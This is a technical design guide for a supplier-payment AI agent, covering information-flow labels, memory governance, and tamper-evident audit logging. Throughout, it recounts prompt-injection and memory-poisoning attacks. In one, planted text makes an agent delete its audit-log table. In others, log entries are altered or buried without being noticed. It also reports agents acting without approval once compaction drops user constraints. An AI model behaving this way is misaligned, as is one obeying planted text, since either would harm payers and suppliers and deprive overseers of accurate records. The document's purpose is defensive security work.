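### Three ways to enforce the zones

The strongest separation gives each zone its own database and key. When the agent handles an invoice for the northern subsidiary, the proxy attaches only the northern key, so even a badly written query can't return southern data. The company has to maintain more databases, which is worthwhile for separating subsidiaries but probably not for separating individual suppliers.

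Namespaces cost less because all entries share one database, where each has a prefix such as `north/harlow/notes`. The harness, not the model, adds the prefix to every query, because an injected instruction could otherwise make the model use another supplier's prefix. One query without a prefix can expose everything in the database, so this method suits the divisions within a subsidiary.

Separate databases and namespaces control where information is stored, but not what happens after the model reads it. If the agent reads a contract and an e-mail and summarises both, the summary may contain secrets from one and false claims from the other. Provenance labels address this by recording, alongside the content, where it came from and how far people may trust or share it. The harness labels content when it arrives and calculates a label for anything the model produces from it.

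Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how to do the calculation. Only people who may read every source may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy source. For the summary, this gives:

```text
                    who may read it                     trust
contract terms      {buyer, clerk, finance manager}     trusted
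Harlow's e-mail     {Harlow, clerk, finance manager}    untrusted
summary of both     {clerk, finance manager}            untrusted
```

The agent can't send the summary to Harlow, because the summary may reveal the contract terms. The agent also can't use it as grounds for changing an account number. The calculation treats every part of the prompt as having influenced the model's output, since nobody can tell exactly which parts did.

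### FIDES, RTBAS and lineage gating

If data is labelled cautiously, everything an agent does after reading one untrusted e-mail counts as untrusted, which soon stops it from working. Costa and colleagues built FIDES to reduce this problem. When a tool returns an untrusted e-mail, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text.

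If the agent needs a fact from the e-mail, a second model with no tools reads the e-mail and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A forged e-mail can make the answer wrong, but the answer can't contain an instruction, so the company can accept it from an untrusted source where it would reject free text. Before each tool call, code checks that any consequential action resulted from trusted content and that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

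FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If the agent e-mails a supplier only when there is a dispute, the e-mail reveals the dispute whatever its text contains.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps labels from spreading by hiding irrelevant text. Before each tool call, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the call depends on. The harness hides the rest, and the call takes its label only from what remains. The researchers built one screener from a language model and another from a small network that measures how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. If a screener wrongly hides a passage, the agent may be less useful, but the label stays correct because the model doesn't see that passage.

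When a call would still break a rule, RTBAS prompts the user. A rule like SEAgent's against acting on untrusted sources would make it prompt the clerks about nearly every payment.

Information can also leak through a stored result that contains no secrets. Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, give the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to draw up a list of 12,400 high-value customers. A marketing agent, which isn't allowed to see incomes, asks for high-value customers and receives the stored list. A filter that searches the list for incomes finds none.

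The proposed remedy is to store each query result with its lineage, a record of the database tables, columns and filters that produced it. The memory returns the result only to agents that are allowed to read every sensitive column in its lineage. Other agents have to run a new query within their own permissions.

| System | Aim | Result in the developers' tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Confidentiality and integrity | Stopped every injection attack on AgentDojo | Completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent with the rules off, but 8–16% more with them on |
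| RTBAS | Confidentiality and integrity | Stopped every targeted attack on AgentDojo | Completed about 2% fewer tasks under attack; interrupts the user |
| Lineage gating | Confidentiality | Cut leak rates of 18.8% and 25.5% to zero in simulations of two databases | About 13 more queries per 100 requests |

Sangaraju and Vissa say that lineage gating's zero leak rate follows from the rule itself, not from their experiment, as long as the lineage is complete. Their more useful experiment left out parts of the lineage. When the records contained only half of the columns, the leak rates were 16.3% and 10.3%. They reached zero only once the records contained 75% of the columns for one database and 90% for the other.

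Software can extract the lineage from each database query, but it may miss columns behind a view, which is a saved query that looks like a table. Sangaraju and Vissa argue that such gaps lead only to unnecessary refusals, because the system treats a result as fully sensitive when extraction fails. That works only if the software detects the failure. A view called "customer summary" may produce no error, even if it uses incomes. The method also misses a risk score calculated from incomes if the lineage lists only the score.

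The accounts-payable agent can use two of these ideas. Its worker already reads attachments in isolation and returns only an amount, an order number and an account number, much as FIDES's second model does. Lineage gating suits the spending figures that the accounts-payable agent shares with other agents.

### Compaction

Compaction means summarising a long conversation to save space in the prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied how it affects side constraints, the user's instructions about how to carry out a task. They asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when a message prompted it to continue, it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the constraint.

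Repeating the constraint immediately after compaction reduced the number to 13, so the agent sometimes ignored a constraint that was in its prompt.

The 17% average survival rate for constraints that Shah and Kathrotia cite comes from the same researchers' larger tests. Most of these used open-weight models and conversations of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, kept between 6.7% and 98% of its constraints, depending on the type of conversation and the compaction prompt. With constraints already present in real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

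Tests on stronger models suggest that the problem persists but is easy to miss if a company only checks whether the agent finishes its work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction barely changed the task scores of frontier agents, but in real coding sessions it dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

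A better design keeps constraints in a list separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any constraint to such a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the constraints. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, text in an invoice can't add to the list. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested a similar list that the harness restores word for word after each compaction, and violations fell from 50% to zero. When a tool result falsely stated that the policy no longer applied, the agent still broke the policy in 2% of cases. The paper concludes that preventing all of these remaining violations requires a way for the operator to exercise authority outside the text the model reads.

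The accounts-payable agent's policy engine already provides this for permanent rules, and temporary instructions need it too. If a clerk tells the agent not to pay Harlow until a dispute is over, the harness should record a hold that the engine enforces, and only a clerk should be able to lift it.

### Consolidation

Many agents turn the transcript of a run into short notes and merge them with older ones, a step called consolidation. The notes often omit where a claim came from. For example, an e-mail claiming that Harlow has changed banks might become the note "Harlow's account ends in 902".

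Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven sets of note-writing instructions, most of them modelled on widely used memory software, with seven models each. They ran each of the 49 combinations on 350 conversations containing a claim that came from a source such as a document, a tool or the assistant itself, and that the user had never endorsed. In 48 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source allowed.

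That count makes the failure sound more frequent than it was. On average, notes gave a claim too much authority in 17.8% of cases, left it out in 74%, and kept it with its proper limits in only 8.2%. The one combination without a failure left out all 350 claims, so it showed no ability to preserve their limits.

Another test used notes that no longer named a source. Agents acted on 50.3% of the claims that the user hadn't authorised and 49.4% of those the user had, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Adding the source to the note's text reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Storing a separate authority label with the note reduced them to 5.8%, and using both reduced them to 2.7%.

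A person or a program has to assign those labels. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message each note came from, and code then set the label according to who had sent that message. From conversation to action, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none. Agents completed about 40% of the authorised tasks either way. The researchers had used some of these cases to choose the models. In the 70 cases they had kept aside, unauthorised actions fell from ten to none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

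### Rollback

When an agent makes a mistake, the harness may return to an earlier point and delete the later messages. Zhang and Yang (2026) showed in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that the deleted text can still affect the agent. The inference server stores intermediate calculations in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt at every step. If the application continues the same server session after a rollback, the cache may still contain calculations from the deleted messages.

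In their tests, an attacker's text named a false recipient for a sensitive file. The application then rejected that part of the conversation and removed it from the transcript. In 25 of 63 cases, the agent still sent the file to the attacker's recipient, even though the request no longer contained the attacker's text. Of the seven open-weight models tested, two failed in all nine of their cases and three never failed. Seven of the 25 failures were caused by text that mentioned the recipient without giving an explicit command.

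Rebuilding the cache from the cleaned transcript prevented every failure. Caches that reuse calculations only for text in the new request don't have this problem. Zhang and Yang treat commercial providers' hidden caches as unknown. If a provider doesn't reveal what it keeps, Shah and Kathrotia advise resending the full prompt without any saved server state.

The accounts-payable harness should start a new server session for each invoice and after every rollback. It must also remove any notes the agent saved during the rolled-back steps, or the next run will load them.

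### Memory poisoning

Persistent memory lets an attacker plant text in one session that causes harm in a later one. Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which a user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and the assistant does nothing unusual. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves them to its memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule.

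Attackers can plant instructions in an agent's memory without direct access to it. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions in it and later recalled them on other websites. An attacker could send the accounts-payable agent an invoice stating that Harlow's small invoices never need a matching order. If the agent saves that as a supplier note, a second invoice weeks later can exploit the note without containing anything suspicious. The policy engine would still refuse to pay an account that isn't on file, but the agent would be relying on false information about the company's procedures.

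**Checks on writing.** Microsoft advises saving a memory only when an authorised program asks and the user intended it, and recording its source, the time and the model version. Microsoft 365 Copilot also uses classifiers to remove suspected injections, and checks that each explicit memory write fits what the user asked for. Microsoft doesn't report how often these checks fail. The accounts-payable agent's notes are simple, so it can use a stricter check, in which code accepts only a few fields, such as payment terms in days, file format and usual invoice date. There is no field for an exemption from order matching, so the agent can't save one.

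**Checks on recall.** A memory that was harmless when saved may be out of date or dangerous in a new task. Microsoft advises checking each memory again for relevance, age and malicious content, and never letting it override safety controls. The check also requires a record of where the memory came from. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a cryptographically protected history to each entry, so a note based on untrusted text remains untrusted after the agent saves and reloads it. According to the paper, FIDES loses this history once a derived note enters memory. A builder who uses FIDES therefore has to store the history separately.

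Deleting supplier notes after 90 days limits how long a planted note can influence the agent, although an attacker can plant another by sending a new invoice. Old notes also cause mistakes when there is no attack. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which an agent whose memory only added entries did worse than one with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Removing the contradicted entries kept the agent accurate, so the harness should replace an old note when a supplier's terms change rather than wait for it to expire.

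**Rollback of memory.** If the harness keeps earlier versions and logs every write, the company can restore the notes to their state before an attack. Deleting only a planted note may not be enough, because the agent may have written others based on it. The company can find and remove those by tracing the notes' lineage.

### When one untrusted item taints the rest

Labels that follow content have a cost, because merging can only make them stricter. Suppose one stored item in 50 is untrusted, and the harness merges 100 items into a summary. If untrusted items occur independently, the chance that the summary contains none is:

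```text
(1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.13
```

About 87% of such summaries would therefore count as untrusted. Confidentiality has the same problem. If a summary covers contracts from ten departments, the finance manager may end up as the only person allowed to read it.

Zhan and colleagues measured the effect by giving every note the strictest label that any of its possible sources required. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did completed authorised tasks, compared with 53.9% under accurate labels. Across the whole process, both fell to zero, so the memory was safe only because the agent could no longer act on it.

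Shah and Kathrotia collect four remedies:

- Summarise trusted and untrusted messages separately. This is simple and keeps the trusted summary usable, but the agent then has to connect related facts from two summaries.
- Label each claim within a summary. This is more precise, but a model usually has to match each claim to its source. In Zhan and colleagues' test, 0.6% of the labels gave a note too much authority.
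- Replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the other messages as they are. In coding tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this solved as many problems as summarising did, at lower cost. The harness can fetch an invoice again, but it can't do the same for a screen that has since changed.
- Keep untrusted results in variables, as FIDES does. This works well when the agent only has to pass the data on, and less well when it has to reason about the text.

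The accounts-payable agent can avoid most merging. It handles one invoice at a time, keeps separate notes for each supplier, and doesn't need a summary of its whole memory. The finance department can produce spending reports directly from the order database.

Sometimes the company needs to accept information from an untrusted source. When Harlow really changes banks, it may well send the news by e-mail. After a clerk has phoned Harlow and approved the change, the system should create a new verified record that contains only the confirmed account number and the clerk's name. The e-mail should keep its "untrusted" label, because the clerk confirmed only the account number.

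## Logging every action

Suppose Harlow Packaging phones in March because it hasn't received £1,900 for its February invoice. The payment system shows that the money went to an account ending in 902, which a clerk had apparently verified. The paying company can use a log of the agent's actions to find out who approved that account, what the clerk saw and which other payments relied on it.

Monitoring software can also compare the log with the agent's normal behaviour. During recovery, the company can use the log to trace every note and payment that depended on the false account. The log also helps establish whether the clerk, the agent or a faulty rule was responsible.

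*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says an auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Logs often lack the context. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's first attempt to e-mail customer data to an outsider, a person approves a reworded version, and the agent sends it. A log of successful calls would contain only the final e-mail, so the harness must also record refusals, failures, retries and approvals.

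Nian and colleagues also point out that if a rule depends on a fact the log omits, nobody can check compliance later, however many events the log contains. For example, rule 4 allows a payment up to the order's unpaid balance. The payment changes that balance, so the log must include the balance at the time of the decision.

### One audit record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record with eight fields, from the model's proposed action to the action's effects. Shah and Kathrotia add the agent's memory and server state. The record below combines the two designs to log the legitimate £3,200 payment to Harlow's old account.

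| Field | What it holds | For the Harlow payment |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Record number, run, and time by the harness's clock | 48,213; run for invoice 2207; 10:14:32 on 7 October |
| Parties | The responsible person, the agent, and the versions of the model, harness and rules | Finance manager; accounts-payable agent; rules version 12 |
| Inputs | An identifier, hash and provenance label for each item in the prompt | Invoice e-mail, untrusted; order 4471, trusted; supplier record, verified |
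| Proposed call | The tool and arguments the model produced | `draft_payment`: order 4471, £3,200, account ending 118 |
| Checks | Each rule's result and the facts behind it | Rules 2, 3 and 4 passed; account matches; no earlier draft; unpaid balance £3,200 |
| Approval | Who approved the call, what they saw, and how often the approval has been used | None required |
| Executed call | The exact request that went out | The same values, with the key `pay-2207-1` |
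| Result | What the outside system returned | Draft 9917 created |
| State | Constraints in force, memory version and server session | No hold on Harlow; notes version 31; session 2207 |
| Link | The hash of the previous record | `5b0c…` |

The log records the proposed and executed calls in separate fields because a fault in the harness could change the values between proposal and execution. An investigator can use the hash of each input, a short value calculated from its contents, to confirm that a stored invoice is the one the agent read. The state field can reveal an incomplete rollback.

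Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning. It differs between providers, it may contain private material, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Reasoning can still help an investigator, but it may not accurately explain why the model acted, so it shouldn't replace any of these fields.

The harness should write the record before it sends the call, then add the result in a follow-up entry with the same number. If it wrote everything afterwards, a crash between the call and the write could leave a payment with no record. The engine should refuse the payment if the log store hasn't confirmed the first entry. This means that an outage of the log store also stops payments, which is tolerable for a company that pays its suppliers once a day.

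### A store the agent can't change

The model shouldn't write the log, because it may misreport what it read or did, and it shouldn't have access to where the log is stored. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback makes the agent issue a database command that lists all users and then deletes the table containing the audit log. If the agent's database credentials let it delete that table, the attack removes the record of what it did.

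The log therefore belongs on a separate machine, and the harness should be able to add records but not edit or delete them. The accounts-payable configuration needs one more route through the proxy for this:

```yaml
- {host: log.internal, allow: [POST /records], attach: log_appender}
```

The harness must also determine each input's source itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of a check that relied on statements in tool results about where data came from. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the call that produced it fixed the problem.

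Logging by the harness matters more when an agent is isolated, because isolation can block a company's other monitoring. Anthropic reports that corporate security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Hash chains

The agent can't edit the separate store, but an administrator or an intruder might. A hash chain makes many such changes visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short value of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives it too. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

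```text
h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)
```

H is the hash function, usually SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Here are three records from the fraud in February, with invented and shortened hashes:

```text

hash
start                                                  0000
record 1   agent requests account 902 for Harlow       H(0000 ‖ record 1) = 7c1e
record 2   clerk Reed approves account 902             H(7c1e ‖ record 2) = a94b
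record 3   agent drafts £1,900 to account 902          H(a94b ‖ record 3) = 3fd0
```

Suppose Reed gains access to the store and replaces his name in record 2 with a colleague's. An auditor who recalculates that record's hash gets e217 instead of a94b. If Reed also replaces a94b with e217, the hash of record 3 no longer matches, because its calculation started from a94b.

Reed could recalculate that hash too. The hash function is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole store can build a new chain without errors. Only someone who kept a copy of 3fd0 elsewhere can detect the change.

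Deleting records 2 and 3 is even easier for him, because record 1 on its own is a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a test of a chain with signed entries. The check caught changes to an entry's identity, time or tool, as well as forged signatures, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last event, because no later event could reveal the change. Their full system groups events into batches of 100, calculates one hash for each batch, and publishes a value derived from that hash on a blockchain. It caught every change, including forks, in which someone shows two auditors different versions of the log.

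| Change to the log | Plain chain | Chain with its latest hash kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a middle record and leave the later hashes alone | Visible | Visible |
| Edit a record and recalculate all later hashes | Not visible | Visible if the record predates the saved hash |
| Cut off the end | Not visible | Visible if the missing records predate the saved hash |
| Show two auditors different versions | Not visible | Visible if both check against the same saved hash |
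| Never record an action | Not visible | Not visible |

The more often the store sends out its latest hash, the fewer records an attacker can alter unnoticed. If it sends the hash every ten minutes, the attacker can alter at most the last ten minutes of records. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests saving the hash in storage where it can't be changed or in a transparency log, a public list that people can only add to.

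Publishing on a blockchain lets organisations that don't trust each other check a log without first agreeing on who will hold the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing in batches of 100 costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They say write-once storage is enough for internal audits. The accounts-payable agent can use write-once storage, with an extra copy of the latest hash sent to the company's auditor before each payment run.

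*Governed MCP* (2026) guarantees the log's integrity only between restarts of the machine. A builder can extend the guarantee across restarts by putting the last hash of the old chain in the first record of the new one.

Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The ranking is a little misleading, because append-only storage that prevents deletions protects the end of a log better than a hash chain on an ordinary disk. Signatures also stop helping once an attacker controls the machine that holds the signing key. The attacker can't rewrite records whose hashes are already stored elsewhere, but can add false ones.

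### Actions that never reach the log

A hash chain can't prove that the harness recorded every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. AEGIS intercepts tool calls by modifying the library an agent's program uses to call the model, so it misses any call made outside that library. For example, if an agent writes a script that contacts a service directly, AEGIS doesn't record the contact.

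Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. They haven't built this, and the recorder would still miss actions that bypass it.

The remedy is simpler for the accounts-payable agent because its proxy is the only route to the network. The policy engine on the proxy's machine can record each decision separately, and the company can compare those entries with the harness's log. Every day, it can also compare both logs with the payment system's list. A draft without a matching record means the logging failed or something bypassed the agent's controls, and either is a reason to hold the payment run.

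### What recording costs

AEGIS and the Agent Flight Recorder both chain their records. AEGIS is mainly a firewall. It searches each call's arguments for signs of attack, applies the company's policies, and then allows, blocks or holds the call. It signs and records every decision. In its developers' tests, it blocked all 48 prepared attacks but also stopped six of 500 harmless calls. The Agent Flight Recorder doesn't decide whether calls go ahead, but it records more about each action than AEGIS does.

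| System | Median time per action | What the time covers | Record size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 8.3 milliseconds | The whole interception, including the network round trip and policy check | Not reported |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds | Recording | 512 bytes |
| Shah and Kathrotia's prototype | 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds | Recording and checks in code, depending on the type of event | 421 to 711 bytes; 524 on average |

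AEGIS takes over 150 times as long as the Agent Flight Recorder, but it does much more. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the protection added only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Most of the events were synthetic. On 38 events from real coding sessions, the extra time was about 14 microseconds.

A thousand records take up about 0.5 MB, so storing them costs little. If the accounts-payable agent takes ten actions for each of 300 daily invoices, it produces about 1.6 MB of records a day, or 400 MB in 250 working days. The invoices and transcripts that the records refer to need more space.

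Screenshots are far larger. For an agent that operates programs through the screen, Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand records. The harness has to store screenshots because it can't fetch them again later, but it can save space by keeping only the relevant part of the screen or only what changed since the last image.

The hash should cover every field in the record. Nian and colleagues, who include two of AEGIS's developers, place AEGIS's records at their highest level of integrity. However, the simplified code in the AEGIS paper calculates the hash from the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, and leaves out the decision. If the full program does the same, someone could change "block" to "allow" in an old record without breaking the chain.

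If two simultaneous calls read the same previous hash before either saves its record, the chain splits in two. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by passing all records through a single writer.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused a failure. That step may have happened long before the harmful call. If the agent pays an invoice too early because of a planted note about Harlow's terms, the cause is the e-mail that produced the note, which perhaps arrived weeks earlier. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, where the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

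They argue that ordinary logs are insufficient, recording tool calls but not how information moves between the agent's prompt, memory and environment. Their harness logs eight kinds of transfer, such as reading a document, summarising a conversation, saving a note or passing work to a sub-agent.

They tested this on 240 runs, half of them with a planted fault. There were six types of fault, with 20 runs each:

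- instructions hidden in a document that also gave a false source
- constraints that disappeared when the harness summarised the conversation
- notes that gained authority when the harness merged them
- approvals that the agent used again after a rollback
- rollbacks that left old state on the inference server
- sub-agents that exceeded their permissions or passed on untrusted data

| What the harness recorded | Faults detected | Benign runs flagged | Responsible step identified |
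|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Full records, checks in code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The tracing spans follow OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording the steps of a program. They didn't include lasting records of approvals, so the checker flagged many approved actions. The checks in code missed only summaries that kept every name and identifier but lost a constraint in rewording.

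These results overstate the advantage of full records. Shah and Kathrotia planted the types of fault that their records were designed to expose, and the two simpler logs lacked the fields needed to detect most of them. The researchers also used controlled tests and say that live systems need broader evaluation. A company therefore can't use the 98.3% to predict how many real failures it would catch. Builders can learn more from the result for tool-call logs, probably the first kind most of them would write, which missed five-sixths of these faults.

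The researchers also removed groups of fields to find out which mattered most. The share of steps they identified correctly fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the sources and labels of inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without approvals and server state, and to 83.3% without the record of what each summary had changed. This order depends on the mix of planted faults. Shah and Kathrotia still advise existing projects to start by logging actions and approvals, then add sources.

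Anthropic is more pessimistic about logs. It warns that after a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised call, with no sign that anything went wrong. That is true if the log records only calls, but if it also records inputs, an investigator can see that the agent had just read an outsider's document. This helps less with the accounts-payable agent, because it reads outsiders' e-mails before every payment. The investigator would also have to read the e-mail.

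Log records are easier to search when they have separate fields. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for a policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search on the right field returned just that match. They wrote both the incidents and the searches themselves. A company with a mature logging system may already have similar fields.

Investigators can recover a little information without a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words. After the researchers removed all names and identifiers, the method attributed text to the right agent in about 21–24% of cases, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method must be set up before the agents write anything, and it can't show whether they followed a rule.

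Even a complete log shows only the technical cause. The records might show that Reed approved the account without phoning Harlow, but the company must still decide how to divide the blame between Reed and the manager who gave him 200 requests a day.

### Secrets, personal data and retention

A log that contains every input can be as valuable to a thief as the systems it protects. The accounts-payable agent's proxy attaches keys after the harness has written its record, which keeps the company's keys out of the log. Other secrets can still arrive in an e-mail or a pasted instruction. AEGIS uses patterns to find card numbers, access tokens and similar data, and replaces them with a label. The harness must make these replacements before it writes the record, because entries in an append-only store can't be edited afterwards. Patterns miss secrets in unusual formats, so access to the log still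 needs to be restricted.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. An ordinary hash wouldn't hide an eight-digit bank account number, because a thief could hash all 100 million possible numbers within minutes and find the match. Text that an auditor may need to read, such as an invoice or an approval request, should go into a separate encrypted store, with only its hash in the chain.

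The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. It derives these keys from one key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read every event in that batch.

Data protection law may require a company to delete personal data, but deleting a record breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* keeps the records and erases only their encrypted contents. The hashes still match because they cover a digest of the contents, not the encrypted copy. The system also records each deletion in the chain.

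Another method is to destroy the encryption key. In the Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one event's key isn't enough, because the system can derive it again from the batch key. Destroying the batch key makes the whole batch unreadable unless the company first re-encrypts the other events. Erasing the contents suits a request about one person better, as long as the company also deals with its backups. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying a key satisfies EU data protection law depends on the country and on what the remaining data reveals.

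The agent's memory also affects how long the company must keep a log. If the agent keeps a supplier note for 90 days, the company must keep the transcript behind it at least as long, or nobody can trace the note to its source. The company usually has to keep payment records much longer, for tax and accounting reasons. It can delete the text of routine e-mails sooner and keep the amounts, decisions and approvals.

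### When other agents read the log

Companies increasingly use agents to search logs and investigate incidents, which gives attackers another route for prompt injection. Anthropic noticed this after its phishing exercise, when staff posted the successful prompt in the company's internal Slack to discuss it and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a canary, a unique piece of text that would reveal whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

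Outsiders can plant text in logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite an attack on agents that manage computer systems. The attackers sent requests that left misleading entries in the monitoring data, and the agents responded by compromising their own systems. A filter based on the structure of the data blocked the attacks without making the agents less useful.

Text from a forged invoice should keep its "untrusted" label in the log. An agent that searches the accounts-payable log should normally receive only fields such as the amount, rule and result. If it has to read the original e-mail, it should do so without access to tools. An attacker might also send thousands of e-mails to bury one suspicious record. Shah and Kathrotia regard such flooding as an unsolved problem, but limiting how many messages the agent processes from each sender would make it harder.

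### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The full text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting monitoring after the system goes on sale, and monitoring the system in operation.

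These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

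An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under these rules, but one that also ranks job applicants probably is. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that logs of system events alone don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. This is the paper's interpretation, not a court's. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers or weak oversight, which a list of tool calls doesn't capture. Recording what each approver saw would fill part of that gap, and the accounts-payable company needs the same information to find out why Reed approved account 902.

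## Detecting abnormal behaviour and responding to alerts

The company learned of the Harlow fraud in March, when the supplier complained, although the log had held the evidence since February. Software that checks the log as records arrive can raise an alert sooner, perhaps before the money is gone. Anomaly detection does this by flagging behaviour that differs from what the agent normally does on the same kind of task, but it also flags harmless actions. Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems.

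### Why older detectors misfire

Many companies already run software that flags unusual behaviour by employees, using thresholds based on how fast people work. A clerk who opens 40 supplier records in ten minutes may be copying the list, but an agent might open as many while processing invoices. If the company raises the threshold until the alerts stop, an attacker who controls the agent can copy records at the agent's normal speed without triggering an alert.

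Detectors for ordinary programs rely on the program taking the same steps every time. A payroll program sends the same database queries each month, so a new query is suspicious. But an agent can reach the same goal in different ways. It may read the order before the supplier record for one invoice and after it for the next. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that checks only for commands from git, a program for managing code, and so misses an agent that gets a similar result with other common tools.

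An agent's behaviour also changes when the company changes the model or the prompt. An instruction to double-check totals could add a second order lookup to every run and set off hundreds of alerts. Detection may also get worse without any sign of trouble. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five rules to recorded runs from 22 models. Depending on the model, the rules caught 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and flagged 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs. Different attacks succeeded against different models, which probably explains part of the range.

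### A baseline for the accounts-payable agent

A baseline describes normal behaviour, so that software can compare new runs with it. Each task needs its own. Answering a clerk's question about last year's spending may take fifty supplier records, while paying an invoice takes one. This baseline is for paying an invoice:

| Signal | Normal run | Worth an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tools | Reads the invoice, order and supplier record in any order, then drafts a payment | Drafts a payment before reading the supplier record |
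| Arguments | An amount in line with the supplier's past invoices | Three times the supplier's previous highest amount |
| Destinations | The routes on the proxy's list | A request to any other address, even though the proxy refuses it |
| Data volume | One order and one supplier record | More than five supplier records |
| Retries after refusal | None | A refused payment, then a request to change the account |
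| Credentials | None, because the proxy attaches the keys | A request that already contains a key |

The company can take the normal values from its log. At 300 invoices a day, the log records about 18,000 runs in a quarter, which has about 60 working days. The builder removes the runs that clerks later corrected, then sets each numerical threshold so that only one normal run in 1,000 exceeds it. Each threshold will then cause a false alert about every three working days.

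Before releasing a new model or prompt, the builder should run last month's invoices through it in a test system and compare the results with the old baseline. If the new version reads every order twice, the builder can find out why before deciding whether to accept the change. The log already records which version handled each invoice, so the software can apply the right baseline.

### Fixed rules and tripwires

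The simplest detector compares each log record with a list of suspicious actions. For the accounts-payable agent, the list could include a request that contains a key, or requests to change five suppliers' bank details within an hour. As Axelsson notes, this approach finds known attacks quickly but has difficulty with unknown ones, and someone must keep the list up to date.

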